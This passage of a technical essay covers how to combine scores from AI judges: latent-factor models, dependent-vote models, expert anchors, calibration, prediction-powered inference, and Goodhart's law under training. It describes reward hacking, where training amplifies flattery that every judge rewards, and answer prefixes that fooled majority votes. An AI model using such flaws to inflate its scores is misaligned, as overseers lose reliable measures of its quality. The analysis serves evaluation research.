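4. **Pick out quality.** By default, the factor with the largest eigenvalue counts as quality, and the judges' loadings on it become their weights.

Step 2 chooses S and L to minimise

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert\hat\Theta-(S-L)\rVert_F^2+\gamma\left(\lVert S\rVert_1+\tau\lVert L\rVert_*\right),$$

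where Θ̂ is the precision matrix estimated from the scores. The first term penalises poor fit, the second penalises direct links, and the third keeps the number of hidden factors small. The developer has to choose γ and τ, which decide how much of the dependence counts as a link between two judges and how much as a hidden factor.

Even if L is known exactly, it doesn't determine the factors in step 3. Mixing quality and length bias in suitable proportions gives two new factors that produce the same L, just as rotating the axes of a graph leaves the points where they were. *CARE* rules out such mixtures by assuming that the hidden factors are independent, differ in strength and have *orthogonal* patterns of connections to the judges. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying their values for each judge and adding the products gives zero.

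Orthogonality is a demanding assumption for biases like length. It requires the products of each judge's loadings on quality and length to sum to zero. If no judge penalizes quality or length, none of these products is negative, so they sum to zero only if the judges that favor length don't respond to quality at all. Small departures from orthogonality cause only small errors, provided the factors differ enough in strength. *CARE* also offers a correction that subtracts the other factors' loadings from the weights. In simulations, this correction helped when the loading patterns overlapped and did slight harm when they didn't.

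The other version is for outputs that fall into hidden categories. With one bias, such as length, there might be four: good and short, good and long, bad and short, and bad and long. This version uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them. It then takes one judge from each group, multiplies their three scores for each output, and averages the products over all outputs. Repeating this for every trio gives a three-way table, or *tensor*. The table is the sum of four parts, one per category, each calculated from the category's share of the outputs and the judges' average scores for it.

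Under fairly general conditions, a three-way table of this kind has only one such decomposition, so the rotation problem disappears. The same principle made three raters enough in the previous section, but here groups of judges replace single raters. The groups must be independent of each other once both quality and the bias are fixed. In a simulation with 12 judges, grouping them at random made the error in the estimated averages more than ten times as large as grouping them by their links. If all the scores and hidden factors are jointly normal, the triple products contain no extra information and only the matrix version is available.

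### How well it works

*CARE* tested both versions with 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On each of six datasets with numerical scores, the matrix version had the lowest average error. Its error was on average about 15% lower than that of a plain mean, ranging from 5% lower on summaries to 33% lower on Yelp reviews. On UltraFeedback, a set of rated assistant answers, its error was 26.8% lower than that of the majority score but only about 9% lower than that of the plain mean.

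On six datasets with two possible verdicts, either the tensor or the matrix version of CARE came first five times, but the wrong version could be less accurate than the plain mean. On Stanford Human Preferences, the tensor version was right 69.5% of the time, the plain mean 63.4% and the matrix version 54.3%. The tests also used human labels from 15% of each dataset to choose settings such as γ, which a developer with no labels would have to guess. In a separate comparison on real outputs, Afrin and Shihab found no advantage for CARE over the plain mean.

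*CARE* can expose some biases. On a set of conference peer reviews, one of the factors it had not labelled as quality correlated at 0.49 with review length. Its tensor version also resisted some crude tricks. Wrong answers that began with "Thought process:" fooled a majority vote 67% of the time but never fooled the tensor version. Wrong answers that began with "Solution" still fooled the tensor version 37% of the time.

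### Is the strongest shared factor quality?

The method works only if it treats the right factor as quality. The tensor version uses the same default rule, since it labels as good the two categories that score highest on the strongest factor in L.

The evidence for the rule comes mostly from datasets where the judges were reasonably good. *CARE* treated each recovered factor in turn as quality and compared the results with human scores. The strongest factor gave the smallest error on all six datasets, but two had no other usable factor, so only four tested the rule. On Review-5K, for example, the average error was 1.95 with the strongest factor and 2.22 with the next best.

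*CARE* found a similar result when bias was added deliberately. It combined ten language models and two human annotators with two simple programs that responded to length or particular words. The strongest factor had loadings of about 0.34 on both human annotators and up to 0.80 on the better models. A weaker factor had a loading of 0.74 on one of the programs and less than 0.1 on the human annotators. But the added bias was concentrated in a few judges, which is the easy case for the rule.

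The rule can fail in simple cases. Suppose three judges check facts and load 0.8 on correctness, while seven judge tone and load 0.8 on agreeableness. Agreeableness is then the strongest shared factor, and adding more judges of tone strengthens it. A fallback rule in *CARE*, which favours the factor that affects judges most evenly, would also favour agreeableness.

*CARE* ran a simulation of this kind. Of the 12 features in each group of judges, three depended only on quality, eight only on a bias and one on both. As the bias grew stronger, the accuracy of the matrix version, the plain mean and the majority vote fell towards chance. The tensor version stayed accurate, but it was given the correct grouping of judges and a small labelled sample showing which categories were good. It separated quality from the bias, but needed the labels to identify which was which.

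A developer should therefore check the default rule against some human-rated outputs before relying on it. For the ten judges who all reward flattery in the same proportion to correctness, choosing a different factor is impossible because their scores contain only one.

### Modelling dependent votes

For approve-or-reject votes, assuming that judges err independently can reverse the verdict. Suppose two judges with an accuracy of 75% always vote alike, and a third, with an accuracy of 80% and errors independent of theirs, disagrees with them. If good and bad answers are equally common, the independent-error model counts both of the pair's votes and puts the odds for their verdict at 3 × 3 to 4, a probability of 69%. But the second vote adds no information, so the correct odds are 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

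Balasubramanian and colleagues represent such dependence with an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring magnets align. Let x_j be 1 if judge j approves and 0 if the judge rejects. For an answer with true label y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}x_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}x_jx_k\Big).$$

The term h describes a judge's own tendency to approve, and the coupling W describes how two judges' votes are related. When W is positive, both judges are more likely to approve together than their separate tendencies imply.

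If the couplings are the same for good and bad answers, they cancel in Bayes' rule, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for redundant judges. If the couplings differ, the best rule also includes terms for pairs of votes, because agreement between two judges is itself evidence about quality.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring evidence of shared errors can greatly reduce accuracy. In their most extreme example, every judge approves half of the good answers and half of the bad ones. The judges nearly all approve or nearly all reject each good answer, but they split on bad ones. The independent-error model gets no information from these votes, so its estimates depend only on the overall share of good answers. A rule based on how lopsided the vote is makes almost no mistakes once there are enough judges.

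A second proof covers judges who are each better than chance. On some good answers, most of them still reject together. Under the independent-error model, this counts as decisive evidence that the answer is bad, so the model's error rate stays above a fixed level however many judges the developer adds. Both proofs assume the developer knows the true dependence between judges, so they show how much information agreement can contain, but not that unlabelled votes are enough to extract it.

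Estimating the dependence between judges requires many judges and a lot of data. With four judges and couplings that depend on the label, there are 21 unknowns: eight tendencies, 12 couplings and the share of good answers. The 16 possible vote patterns have only 15 independent frequencies, so the votes can't determine the model. Five judges give 31 unknowns and 31 frequencies, and six give 43 unknowns and 63 frequencies, though having enough frequencies doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues used six judges to assess relevance, toxicity and summaries, and they report better results than with classical methods. A developer with only three or four judges would do better to drop a near-duplicate judge, or assume that couplings are the same for good and bad answers, than to fit the full model.

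## Tying the estimate to the intended quality with an anchor

If every judge rewards flattery, we can't tell from the scores alone whether flattery is part of quality or an error the judges share. An *anchor* supplies the missing information from outside the scores, such as a few hundred answers labelled by experts, a program that checks results, or a user action whose meaning is nearly certain.

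In the earlier example of ten judges who all reward both correctness and flattery, a one-factor model estimated the reliability of their mean score at 0.84, which implies a correlation of 0.92 with quality. If experts who ignore flattery labelled a sample for correctness without error, the mean score would correlate with their labels at only 0.78, and the shortfall would reveal the error that all ten judges share. The anchor also determines what "quality" means, because if the experts labelled pleasantness instead, the same scores would be tied to that property.

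### A latent-value model for Twitter notifications

Milli and colleagues modeled how much people value Twitter notifications, using a button as the anchor. They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. Value, V, is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 otherwise. They aimed to estimate the probability that V = 1 from everything the user did, such as clicking, replying or retweeting.

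The anchor, A, is the "See less often" button. Milli and colleagues assume that nobody presses it on a notification they value, so P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0. They make three further assumptions about it:

1. Whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button differs between valued and unvalued notifications.
2. Pressing the button doesn't influence any other behaviour in the model. This is plausible because it is usually the last thing a user does with a notification.
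3. Once the user has pressed the button, the other behaviours that affect pressing carry no further information about value. For example, a press after a click is as conclusive as a press without one.

For any combination of other behaviours b, the observed frequencies are then related to the unknown ones by

$$\begin{pmatrix}P(b,A{=}0)\\P(b,A{=}1)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}P(A{=}0\mid b,V{=}0)&P(A{=}0\mid b,V{=}1)\\P(A{=}1\mid b,V{=}0)&P(A{=}1\mid b,V{=}1)\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}P(b,V{=}0)\\P(b,V{=}1)\end{pmatrix}.$$

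Twitter can count both entries on the left. Once the matrix is known, inverting it gives the two unknowns on the right, and dividing P(b, V = 1) by P(b) gives the probability of value. The inverse exists because the first assumption makes the two columns different.

A made-up example shows the inversion. Users click on 1,000 notifications and favourite 200 of them. Suppose they press "See less often" on 15% of the clicked notifications they don't value, and on none that they do. If they press it on three of the 200 favourites, then they didn't value 20 of those favourites, since 15% of 20 is three. They valued the other 180, so the probability that a user values a notification they favourited is 0.90.

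The 15% is harder to obtain, because nobody observes which clicked notifications were unvalued. Milli and colleagues estimated how often users click on unvalued notifications by comparing notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose. They assumed users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithmic ones. In the example, if users click on 8% of random notifications, they also click on 8% of the 5,000 unvalued ones, which is 400. If they press the button on 60 of the clicked notifications, the rate is 60/400, or 15%.

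### Why clicks have to influence the anchor

Milli and colleagues compared three versions of the model. The simplest, naive Bayes, treats all behaviours as conditionally independent given value, as the Dawid–Skene model does with raters' votes. Another version adds prerequisites, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. The full model also lets clicking or opening a notification change the chance that the user presses "See less often". The table shows the probability of value that each version gives after some of the behaviours.

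| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | With prerequisites | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click in the notifications tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from the home screen | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Follow a link | −0.302 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Opt out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |

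Naive Bayes gives negative probabilities for eight of the 13 behaviours in the study. To see how this happens in the made-up example, suppose users press the button on 200 of the 10,000 notifications. Half of the notifications are unvalued, so naive Bayes applies a single rate of 200/5,000, or 4%, to every unvalued notification. At that rate, the 60 presses on clicked notifications imply that 1,500 clicked notifications were unvalued, although users clicked on only 1,000. The estimated probability of value after a click is therefore −0.5.

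Adding prerequisites removes most of the negative values, but most behaviours still lower the probability of value from its starting point of 0.5. Milli and colleagues found that users were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they needed to see what it was before rejecting it. Accounting for this in the model raised the probability of value after a click from 0.316 to 0.652.

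However, the new figure for clicks depends little on the anchor, because the full model takes as an input the share of unvalued notifications that users click. In the made-up example, that input means that 400 of the 1,000 clicked notifications are unvalued, so the probability that a clicked notification is valued is 0.60 regardless of how often users press the button. The anchor does affect the estimates for later behaviours, such as favourites and retweets.

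### What the Twitter model assumed

Milli and colleagues took the frequencies of the behaviours from data and set the rest by hand, including the network of influences, the overall 50% share of valued notifications, the meaning of the anchor, and the values of the random and algorithmic notifications. They argue that the overall share mostly rescales the results. The comparison with random notifications is more fragile because, as they point out, an algorithm trained to attract clicks would raise the click rate for reasons other than value, and the model would count those extra clicks as evidence of value.

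Their validation was a qualitative check that behaviours other than opting out raised the probability of value, and that favourites and retweets counted for more than watching a video or following a link. The full model met both conditions. In that model, a long session in the app was also stronger evidence of value after opening a notification from the home screen (0.906) than after clicking on one inside the app (0.641), where the user was already active.

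These checks are weaker than they look. Milli and colleagues added the link from clicks to the button after the earlier version gave implausible results, so the expectations used to test the new version had also guided its design. The probability for opting out is still slightly negative, which suggests that some independence assumption fails. Asking users which notifications they valued would be a better test, and the paper proposes such surveys.

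A failed unit test could serve the same purpose for AI-written code as "See less often", since a program that fails a fair test is almost certainly incorrect. Passing is weaker evidence that the program is correct, because the tests may miss a fault.

### Correcting a judge's error rates

Few user actions have such a clear meaning, so developers more often ask experts to label a small random sample of outputs. The simplest use of these labels is to estimate a judge's error rates. Let t be the share of good answers that the judge approves and f the share of bad ones. If the judge approves a share m of all answers, the share that is truly good, π, satisfies

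$$m=t\pi+f(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{m-f}{t-f}.$$

This is the matrix inversion from the Twitter model, with a judge's verdict replacing the button. The lenient judge from earlier approves 96% of good answers and 75% of bad ones. If it approves 81% of a new batch, only (0.81 − 0.75)/(0.96 − 0.75), or about 29%, of the answers are good.

Small errors in f greatly change the estimated share of good answers. If the developer estimated f from 50 bad answers, its standard error is about 0.06. The share of good answers would be 44% if f were actually 0.69, and zero if it were 0.81. The developer needs far fewer labels when the judge's approval rates for good and bad answers differ widely.

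*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. According to the paper, most existing methods either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or rely on heuristic fixes, such as trying several prompts. Its method can also use different error rates for different kinds of output, which matters if a judge is stricter on code than on essays.

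### Calibrating a panel

To score individual outputs, a developer can use the labels to *calibrate* the panel so that, for example, about 80% of the answers with an estimated probability of 0.8 really are good. Li (2026) does this in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* for judges who choose the better of two answers.

A judge who is right on c of n labelled comparisons gets a weight of log((c + 1)/(n − c + 1)). Being right on 40 of 50 earns a weight of 1.32, while being right on four of five earns only 0.92, because five labels are weaker evidence. A judge who is right on 15 of 50 gets −0.81, so the panel counts its votes in reverse. Adding the weighted votes gives a raw probability p, which is often too extreme because the judges share errors. *Beta calibration* then fits a curve to the labels:

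$$q(p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\log p+b\log(1-p)+c)}}$$

Here c is a fitted constant, not the count of correct verdicts. With a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, the curve leaves p unchanged. With a = 0.5, b = −0.5 and c still 0, it lowers a claimed 95% to 81%.

Calibration corrects the panel's confidence but doesn't remove the effect of flattery from individual scores. In the ten-judge example, a flattering wrong answer can still outrank a plain correct one after any rescaling. To correct the ranking, the developer needs another signal that tracks only flattery. The developer could then use the expert labels to determine how much of that signal to subtract. With an exact measure of flattery, the reliability of the combined score would rise from 0.62 to 0.79.

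### Should weak judges stay in the panel?

Developers often drop their weakest judges. Li argues against this because the panel can reverse the votes of a judge that is right 30% of the time, which makes that judge as informative as one that is right 70% of the time. If the developer knows every judge's accuracy and combines the votes correctly, an extra judge can't make the probabilities worse on average. In practice, the developer has to estimate those accuracies, and an extra judge may add more noise than information.

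Li tested the advice on four labelled benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges, using half of each benchmark for calibration and half for evaluation. Dropping weak judges helped before calibration. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, the five best judges were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full panel.

After calibration, the full panel did best on *log loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.69. On JudgeBench, the loss was 0.016 for the full panel and 0.019 for the best five judges. On RewardBench 2, it was 0.006 and 0.013, respectively. The full panel beat the best three and best five judges on all four benchmarks, but had no advantage over the best ten on LLMBar.

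These losses are suspiciously low. A loss of 0.016 means giving the right answer a probability of about 98%, on a benchmark where a majority vote was right only 70.4% of the time. Li even reports that the majority vote reaches 100% accuracy after beta calibration. But that calibration only rescales the share of votes, so two comparisons with the same vote share still get the same verdict, even if the majority was right about one and wrong about the other.

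One possible explanation is that almost all the labels had the same code, for instance because the better answer was always listed as answer 1. A calibrator could then score almost perfectly by always choosing answer 1. Li attributes the even lower losses of more flexible calibrators to memorising the calibration data, but memorisation would normally make results on separate data worse. The coding explanation is inferred from the published results and has not been confirmed. The reported advantage of the full panel and Li's finding that about 30 labels are enough for calibration both remain unconfirmed until someone repeats the test with the position of the better answer clearly randomised. A developer can find out which version of a particular panel is better by calibrating both and comparing them on labels that neither has used.

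### Correcting an average with prediction-powered inference

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how good a model's outputs are on average. *Prediction-powered inference* combines a judge's verdicts on many outputs with expert labels on a few:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(Y_k-f_k)$$

The first term is the judge's average verdict, f, on N outputs without expert labels. The second is the average difference between the expert label Y and the judge's verdict on n labelled outputs, which estimates the judge's bias.

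Suppose a judge approves 66% of 10,000 answers. Experts label a random sample of 200 further answers and find 120 (60%) good. The judge approves 128 (64%) of the same 200, so its approval rate is four points too high. Subtracting four points from 66% gives a corrected estimate of 62%.

The gain in precision depends on how much the judge's errors vary. In the labelled sample, the judge approved 14 bad answers and rejected six good ones, so the difference Y − f has a variance of about 0.098, compared with 0.24 for the expert labels. The standard error of the corrected average is 2.3 points, compared with 3.5 points for the experts' average alone. The developer would need about 470 expert labels to match that precision without the judge.

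If the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same source as the others and the experts are right, the correction works even when every judge rewards flattery. But it corrects only the average. Subtracting four points from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so a developer who trained a model on the corrected scores would reward flattery as much as before. The labels also describe only the outputs they were sampled from, so the developer needs new labels as the model changes.

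Developers may also want averages for separate topics or languages, each with few labels. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows that using the same labels to choose between estimation methods can be misleading. The cross-validated error score it analyses is too low for an average that uses only the labels and too high for a method that uses no labels, in both cases by the sampling variance of that average. Ranking methods by this score would therefore favour those that follow the noisy labels most closely. The paper proposes a further correction for this bias.

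### How many labels a judge can replace

A poor judge can make the corrected average worse. With 200 labels and half of the answers good, the lenient judge would raise the standard error from 3.5 points to 3.7. The developer can avoid this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight below 1. With the best weight and a very large number of judge verdicts, n expert labels are worth

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

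labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. For the lenient judge, ρ is about 0.30, so 200 labels are worth 220. Doubling their value would take a correlation of 0.71.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The judge in the previous example reduced it by more than half only because it judged 90% of the answers correctly, while about 60% of the model's answers were good.

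A stronger model leaves less room for improvement. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is also right about 90% of its answers. The judge helps most if all its errors are rejections of correct answers. Its squared correlation with the truth is then 0.44, so 200 labels combined with the judge give an estimate as precise as 360 labels alone. As both accuracies approach 100%, the equivalent number of labels approaches 400.

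This limit matters most for the newest models, since a more accurate judge may not exist. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments than the theory allows. The judge still provides cheap scores for every output, but developers can't expect those scores to make a handful of expert labels as informative as thousands.

### When the anchor is wrong

Experts make mistakes too. In the example at the start of this section, a perfect expert's labels revealed the flattery because their correlation with the judges' mean was 0.78 instead of the expected 0.92. An expert with a reliability of 0.74 would produce the same 0.78 even if the judges had no shared error, so we can't tell from one expert's labels which explanation is correct.

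A second expert can help distinguish noise in the expert labels from an error that the judges share. If both experts label the same answers and make independent errors, the correlation between their labels estimates their reliability, as in Spearman's method. A correlation of 0.74 would mean that label noise explains the shortfall. If the correlation were 0.95, correcting for the experts' errors would raise 0.78 only to about 0.81, and the rest of the shortfall would point to a shared error among the judges.

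Afrin and Shihab use the same idea to measure the error variance of a panel's mean score. With only one anchor, the anchor's noise adds to the estimate and looks like shared error, as in the previous section. With two, the developer can subtract each anchor from the mean score and take the covariance of the results. If ē is the error of the mean and η₁ and η₂ are the errors of the anchors, this gives

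$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e-\eta_1,\ \bar e-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)$$

This holds if the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. In a simulation with a true error variance of 0.625, Afrin and Shihab raised the anchor's noise variance from 0 to 1. The one-anchor estimate rose from 0.621 to 1.626, while the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623.

The correction fails if the anchors have the same bias as the judges. Take the earlier panel of four judges whose mean had an error variance of 0.70, of which 0.60 came from an error they all shared. If both anchors contained that error, subtracting either anchor from the mean would remove it from the measured errors. The developer would estimate the error variance at 0.10 and conclude that the panel was much more accurate than it is.

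Real anchors may not agree even roughly. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral, as anchors for answers from a small Qwen model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two anchors had a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so answers that one anchor ranked highly tended to rank low with the other.

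On GSM8K, a program could check the final answers. For problems where at least one of the eight sampled answers was correct, the anchors ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time. The open-ended prompts had no such check, so the negative correlation shows that the anchors disagreed but not which one was wrong. Training reward models on different base models evidently doesn't make them trustworthy anchors. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. They confirmed their two-anchor correction only on simulated data.

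Guaranteeing an upper limit on the panel's error takes far more data than estimating the error. Afrin and Shihab tried to compute such a limit on GSM8K from 80 pairs of answers, with the exact checker as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, so the limit was too loose to be useful. They calculate that making the allowance as small as the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

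## How optimisation breaks the measurement model

The loadings, error variances and expert corrections in the previous sections describe the reference distribution, and optimising the score moves the outputs away from it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the best-known version of Goodhart's law to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

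Optimisation can break the measurement model in three ways. Selection picks outputs whose scores happen to overstate their quality, search finds flaws that every signal rewards, and training changes how scores depend on quality.

### Selection makes quality and error trade off

In the first worked example, the three signals are S_j = Q + e_j, where Q and the errors are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1. If two answers both have a mean score of 3 but their errors average 0 and 1, their qualities must be 3 and 2 respectively. At any fixed mean score, a higher average error implies lower quality, even though error and quality were independent before selection.

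To see how this changes the correlations between signals, split each signal into the mean and a deviation from it:

$$S_j=\bar S+d_j,\qquad d_j=e_j-\bar e$$

Quality drops out of the deviations because every signal contains the same Q. Each deviation has a variance of 2/3, and any two have a covariance of −1/3. They are also independent of the mean, so selecting on the mean changes only the variance of the mean, V. The correlation between two signals is therefore

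$$\mathrm{corr}(S_i,S_j)=\frac{V-\tfrac13}{V+\tfrac23}.$$

Before selection V is 4/3, which gives 0.50. Keeping only high-scoring outputs reduces V.

| Outputs kept | V | Correlation between signals | Squared correlation of the mean with quality | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Top tenth | 0.23 | −0.12 | 0.34 | 1.52 |
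| Only those with a mean of 3 | 0 | −0.50 | undefined | 2.25 |

When all three correlations equal r, the three-signal formula gives a squared loading of r × r / r = r. This is −0.12 in the top tenth and −0.50 at a fixed mean, and both are impossible because the square of a real loading can't be negative. Each signal still correlates at about 0.29 with quality in the top tenth, so the signals are still informative there. Milder selection is more likely to mislead a developer because the formula's estimate looks possible. In the top half, the formula gives each signal a reliability of 0.13, but its squared correlation with quality is 0.22.

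Best-of-n has a similar effect. If a developer saves only the winner from each batch of outputs, the winners' signals correlate at about 0.11 for batches of 10 and about −0.10 for batches of 100. The developer should therefore fit the measurement model to all the outputs drawn, including the rejected ones.

The estimate fitted before selection is still valid. Since Q accounts for three-quarters of the variance of the mean,

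$$E[Q\mid\bar S=m]=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac13}\,m=0.75\,m,$$

and discarding outputs with other scores doesn't change this. A mean score of 3, which is close to the typical winner of 100 draws, still predicts quality of only 2.25. The remaining 0.75 is error. Selection has still worked well here, as the best of 100 by these signals has an average quality of about 2.2, compared with 2.5 for a perfect signal.

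### Search finds flaws that the signals share

Now add a feature c, such as flattery, that raises all three scores without raising quality:

$$S_j=Q+c+e_j$$

Averaging several signals can't remove an error they all share, and training amplifies it. A rater's random mistakes are unrelated to what the answer contains, so their effects mostly cancel over many updates. But if the raters all favour flattery, it earns extra points every time, and each update makes it more common.

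The signals now have the sum Q + c in common. If Q and c are uncorrelated, the correlation between this consensus factor and quality is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(c)}}.$$

Suppose that on the reference distribution Var(Q) is 1 and Var(c) is 0.1. The correlation between Q and the consensus factor is then 0.95, so calling that factor "quality" does little harm. Training then brings most answers to a similar standard, which lowers Var(Q) to 0.2. Some answers also become much more flattering than others, which raises Var(c) to 0.5. The results below assume that the separate errors keep a variance of 1.

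| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two signals | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Reliability of the mean, as estimated by a one-factor model | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Reliability of the mean as a measure of Q | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Correlation of the consensus factor with Q | 0.95 | 0.53 |

After training, 71% of the variance in the factor labelled "quality" comes from flattery, but a developer who refits the model would see little sign of this. The signals still agree, the one-factor model still fits, and its estimate of reliability has fallen only slightly. Adding a fourth signal with the same flaw wouldn't expose the problem, since the tetrad condition would still hold.

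A uniform rise in flattery is even harder to detect, because if it raises every score by one point, all the correlations stay the same.

Expert labels can reveal the change only if they cover the new outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a version of this for training with a penalty on drift. It bounds the loss from training a model on a recalibrated judge instead of the true reward. The bound depends on how accurately the judge was recalibrated on the labelled outputs, and on a *coverage factor*. This factor is large when models on the path between the judge-trained model and the one trained on the true reward often write outputs that are rare in the labelled sample. Even with a thousand labels, it could be very large if the labelled answers contain hardly any flattery.

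### Training changes how scores depend on quality

In the flattery example, every signal still rises by one point when quality rises by one unit, but training can change that too. Psychometricians use the term *measurement invariance* for the requirement that outputs of equal quality have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from. Here the groups are the outputs written before and after training.

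Invariance can fail when training changes how a model uses references. Before training, the model might cite sources mainly when it has relevant facts, so a judge who rewards references is indirectly rewarding accuracy. If training then teaches the model to put references in every answer, references no longer distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. The judge's average score rises and its loading on quality falls, even though the judge's standards haven't changed.

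In the earlier example, the weights were 0.35 for the human rating, 0.57 for the reward model and 0.12 for usage. If training raises the reward-model score by one standard deviation without improving the answers, estimated quality still rises by 0.57. If training also cuts the reward model's loading from 0.8 to 0.2, a real improvement of one unit raises the estimate by 0.41 instead of 0.75.

The people who supply the signals can also change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation system whose suggestions alter its user's preferences. Even in this very simple simulation, optimising the metric can harm the goal. They point out that testing an algorithm on a fixed dataset can't reveal this kind of feedback.

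### Four types of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship with a goal. The mechanisms above match three of them fairly closely.

| Type | What happens | Mechanism here |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on the proxy also selects for the difference between proxy and goal | Selection of high errors |
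| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | Search for shared flaws |
| Causal | An intervention changes the relationship between proxy and goal | Training that changes how scores depend on quality |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals acts on the proxy | Can work through any of these mechanisms |

Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional type as unavoidable, because selecting for high scores on any inexact measure also selects for its error. In one form of the extremal type, *model insufficiency*, a term too small to matter in the observed data becomes important outside that range. The flattery example fits this form well. The other form is a change of regime. Their example is an instrument that underestimates wind speeds above those it was built for. Human raters might similarly become unreliable once answers are too complicated for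 them to check.

For the causal type, they describe a teacher who teaches general test-taking skills before two tests whose scores used to correlate. Those skills may have been a main reason for the correlation, so the scores correlate less once every student has them. Adding references to every answer is closer to what they call *metric manipulation*, in which someone sets the measure directly without changing the goal.

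The adversarial type includes the *cobra effect*, named after a story about colonial India. The authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the reward. Reinforcement learning is similar because it also rewards whatever raises the measure. The first three types can occur even if the model has no goals of its own, though.

The match is imperfect because selection also favours outputs with a high c, so a shared flaw produces some regressional Goodhart even before search reaches unfamiliar outputs. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Shrinking a score toward the average deals with ordinary selection, but a developer needs fresh labels to detect that a loading has changed.

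### When quality keeps rising, stalls or falls

With normal errors, quality lagged behind the score but continued to rise with it. Whether quality keeps rising under other distributions depends on their *tails*, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does under a power law. Other distributions, including the normal, are *light-tailed*.

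*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average quality of outputs scoring at least t changes as t increases, where the score is S = Q + e and quality Q is independent of error e.

If P(e > t + 1)/P(e > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors, average quality rises without limit, provided quality has no maximum. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, average quality returns to its level before selection. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name is a little misleading, because the selected outputs are no worse than average.

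The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high total. For a normal variable, values above five standard deviations are about 110 times rarer than values above four, so a very high score usually combines a fairly high quality with a fairly high error. For a power law with P(e > x) = x⁻³, values above 101 are only 3% rarer than values above 100. A high score is then most likely due to one enormous error, and the output's quality is probably ordinary.

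Exponential errors lie on the boundary between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with such errors, and quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, stricter selection stops helping beyond a certain point. If the errors average 0.2, keeping only the top 20% of outputs by score raises average quality from 0.50 to about 0.81. Selecting more strictly than that raises the average score but not the average quality, because score and quality are uncorrelated among the remaining outputs.

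For power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation can become negative. Their rough rule is to keep no smaller a fraction than

$$\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1},$$

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality before selection. Even with ρ = 0.99, this means stopping at the top 14%. The mean of the three signals has a correlation of 0.87, for which the rule would stop at the top 58%. With normal errors, keeping the top tenth of the same outputs was clearly worthwhile, so the initial correlation alone can't determine how hard it is safe to optimise.

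A developer may also miss the tail in tests. In simulations with bounded quality, *Whether or Where?* (2026) drew up to 512 outputs at a time. Quality always rose with the number of draws under normal errors, and exponential-type errors never produced a clear downturn. Student's t errors, which have power-law tails, did produce downturns with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws, although theory predicts that it eventually falls. A test that finds no downturn by 512 draws therefore doesn't rule out a later one.

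### Why a penalty on drift may not help

The usual penalty on drift from the starting model is based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the trained and starting models produce outputs with the same probabilities. Keeping the divergence small is meant to keep the model producing outputs for which the score is accurate.

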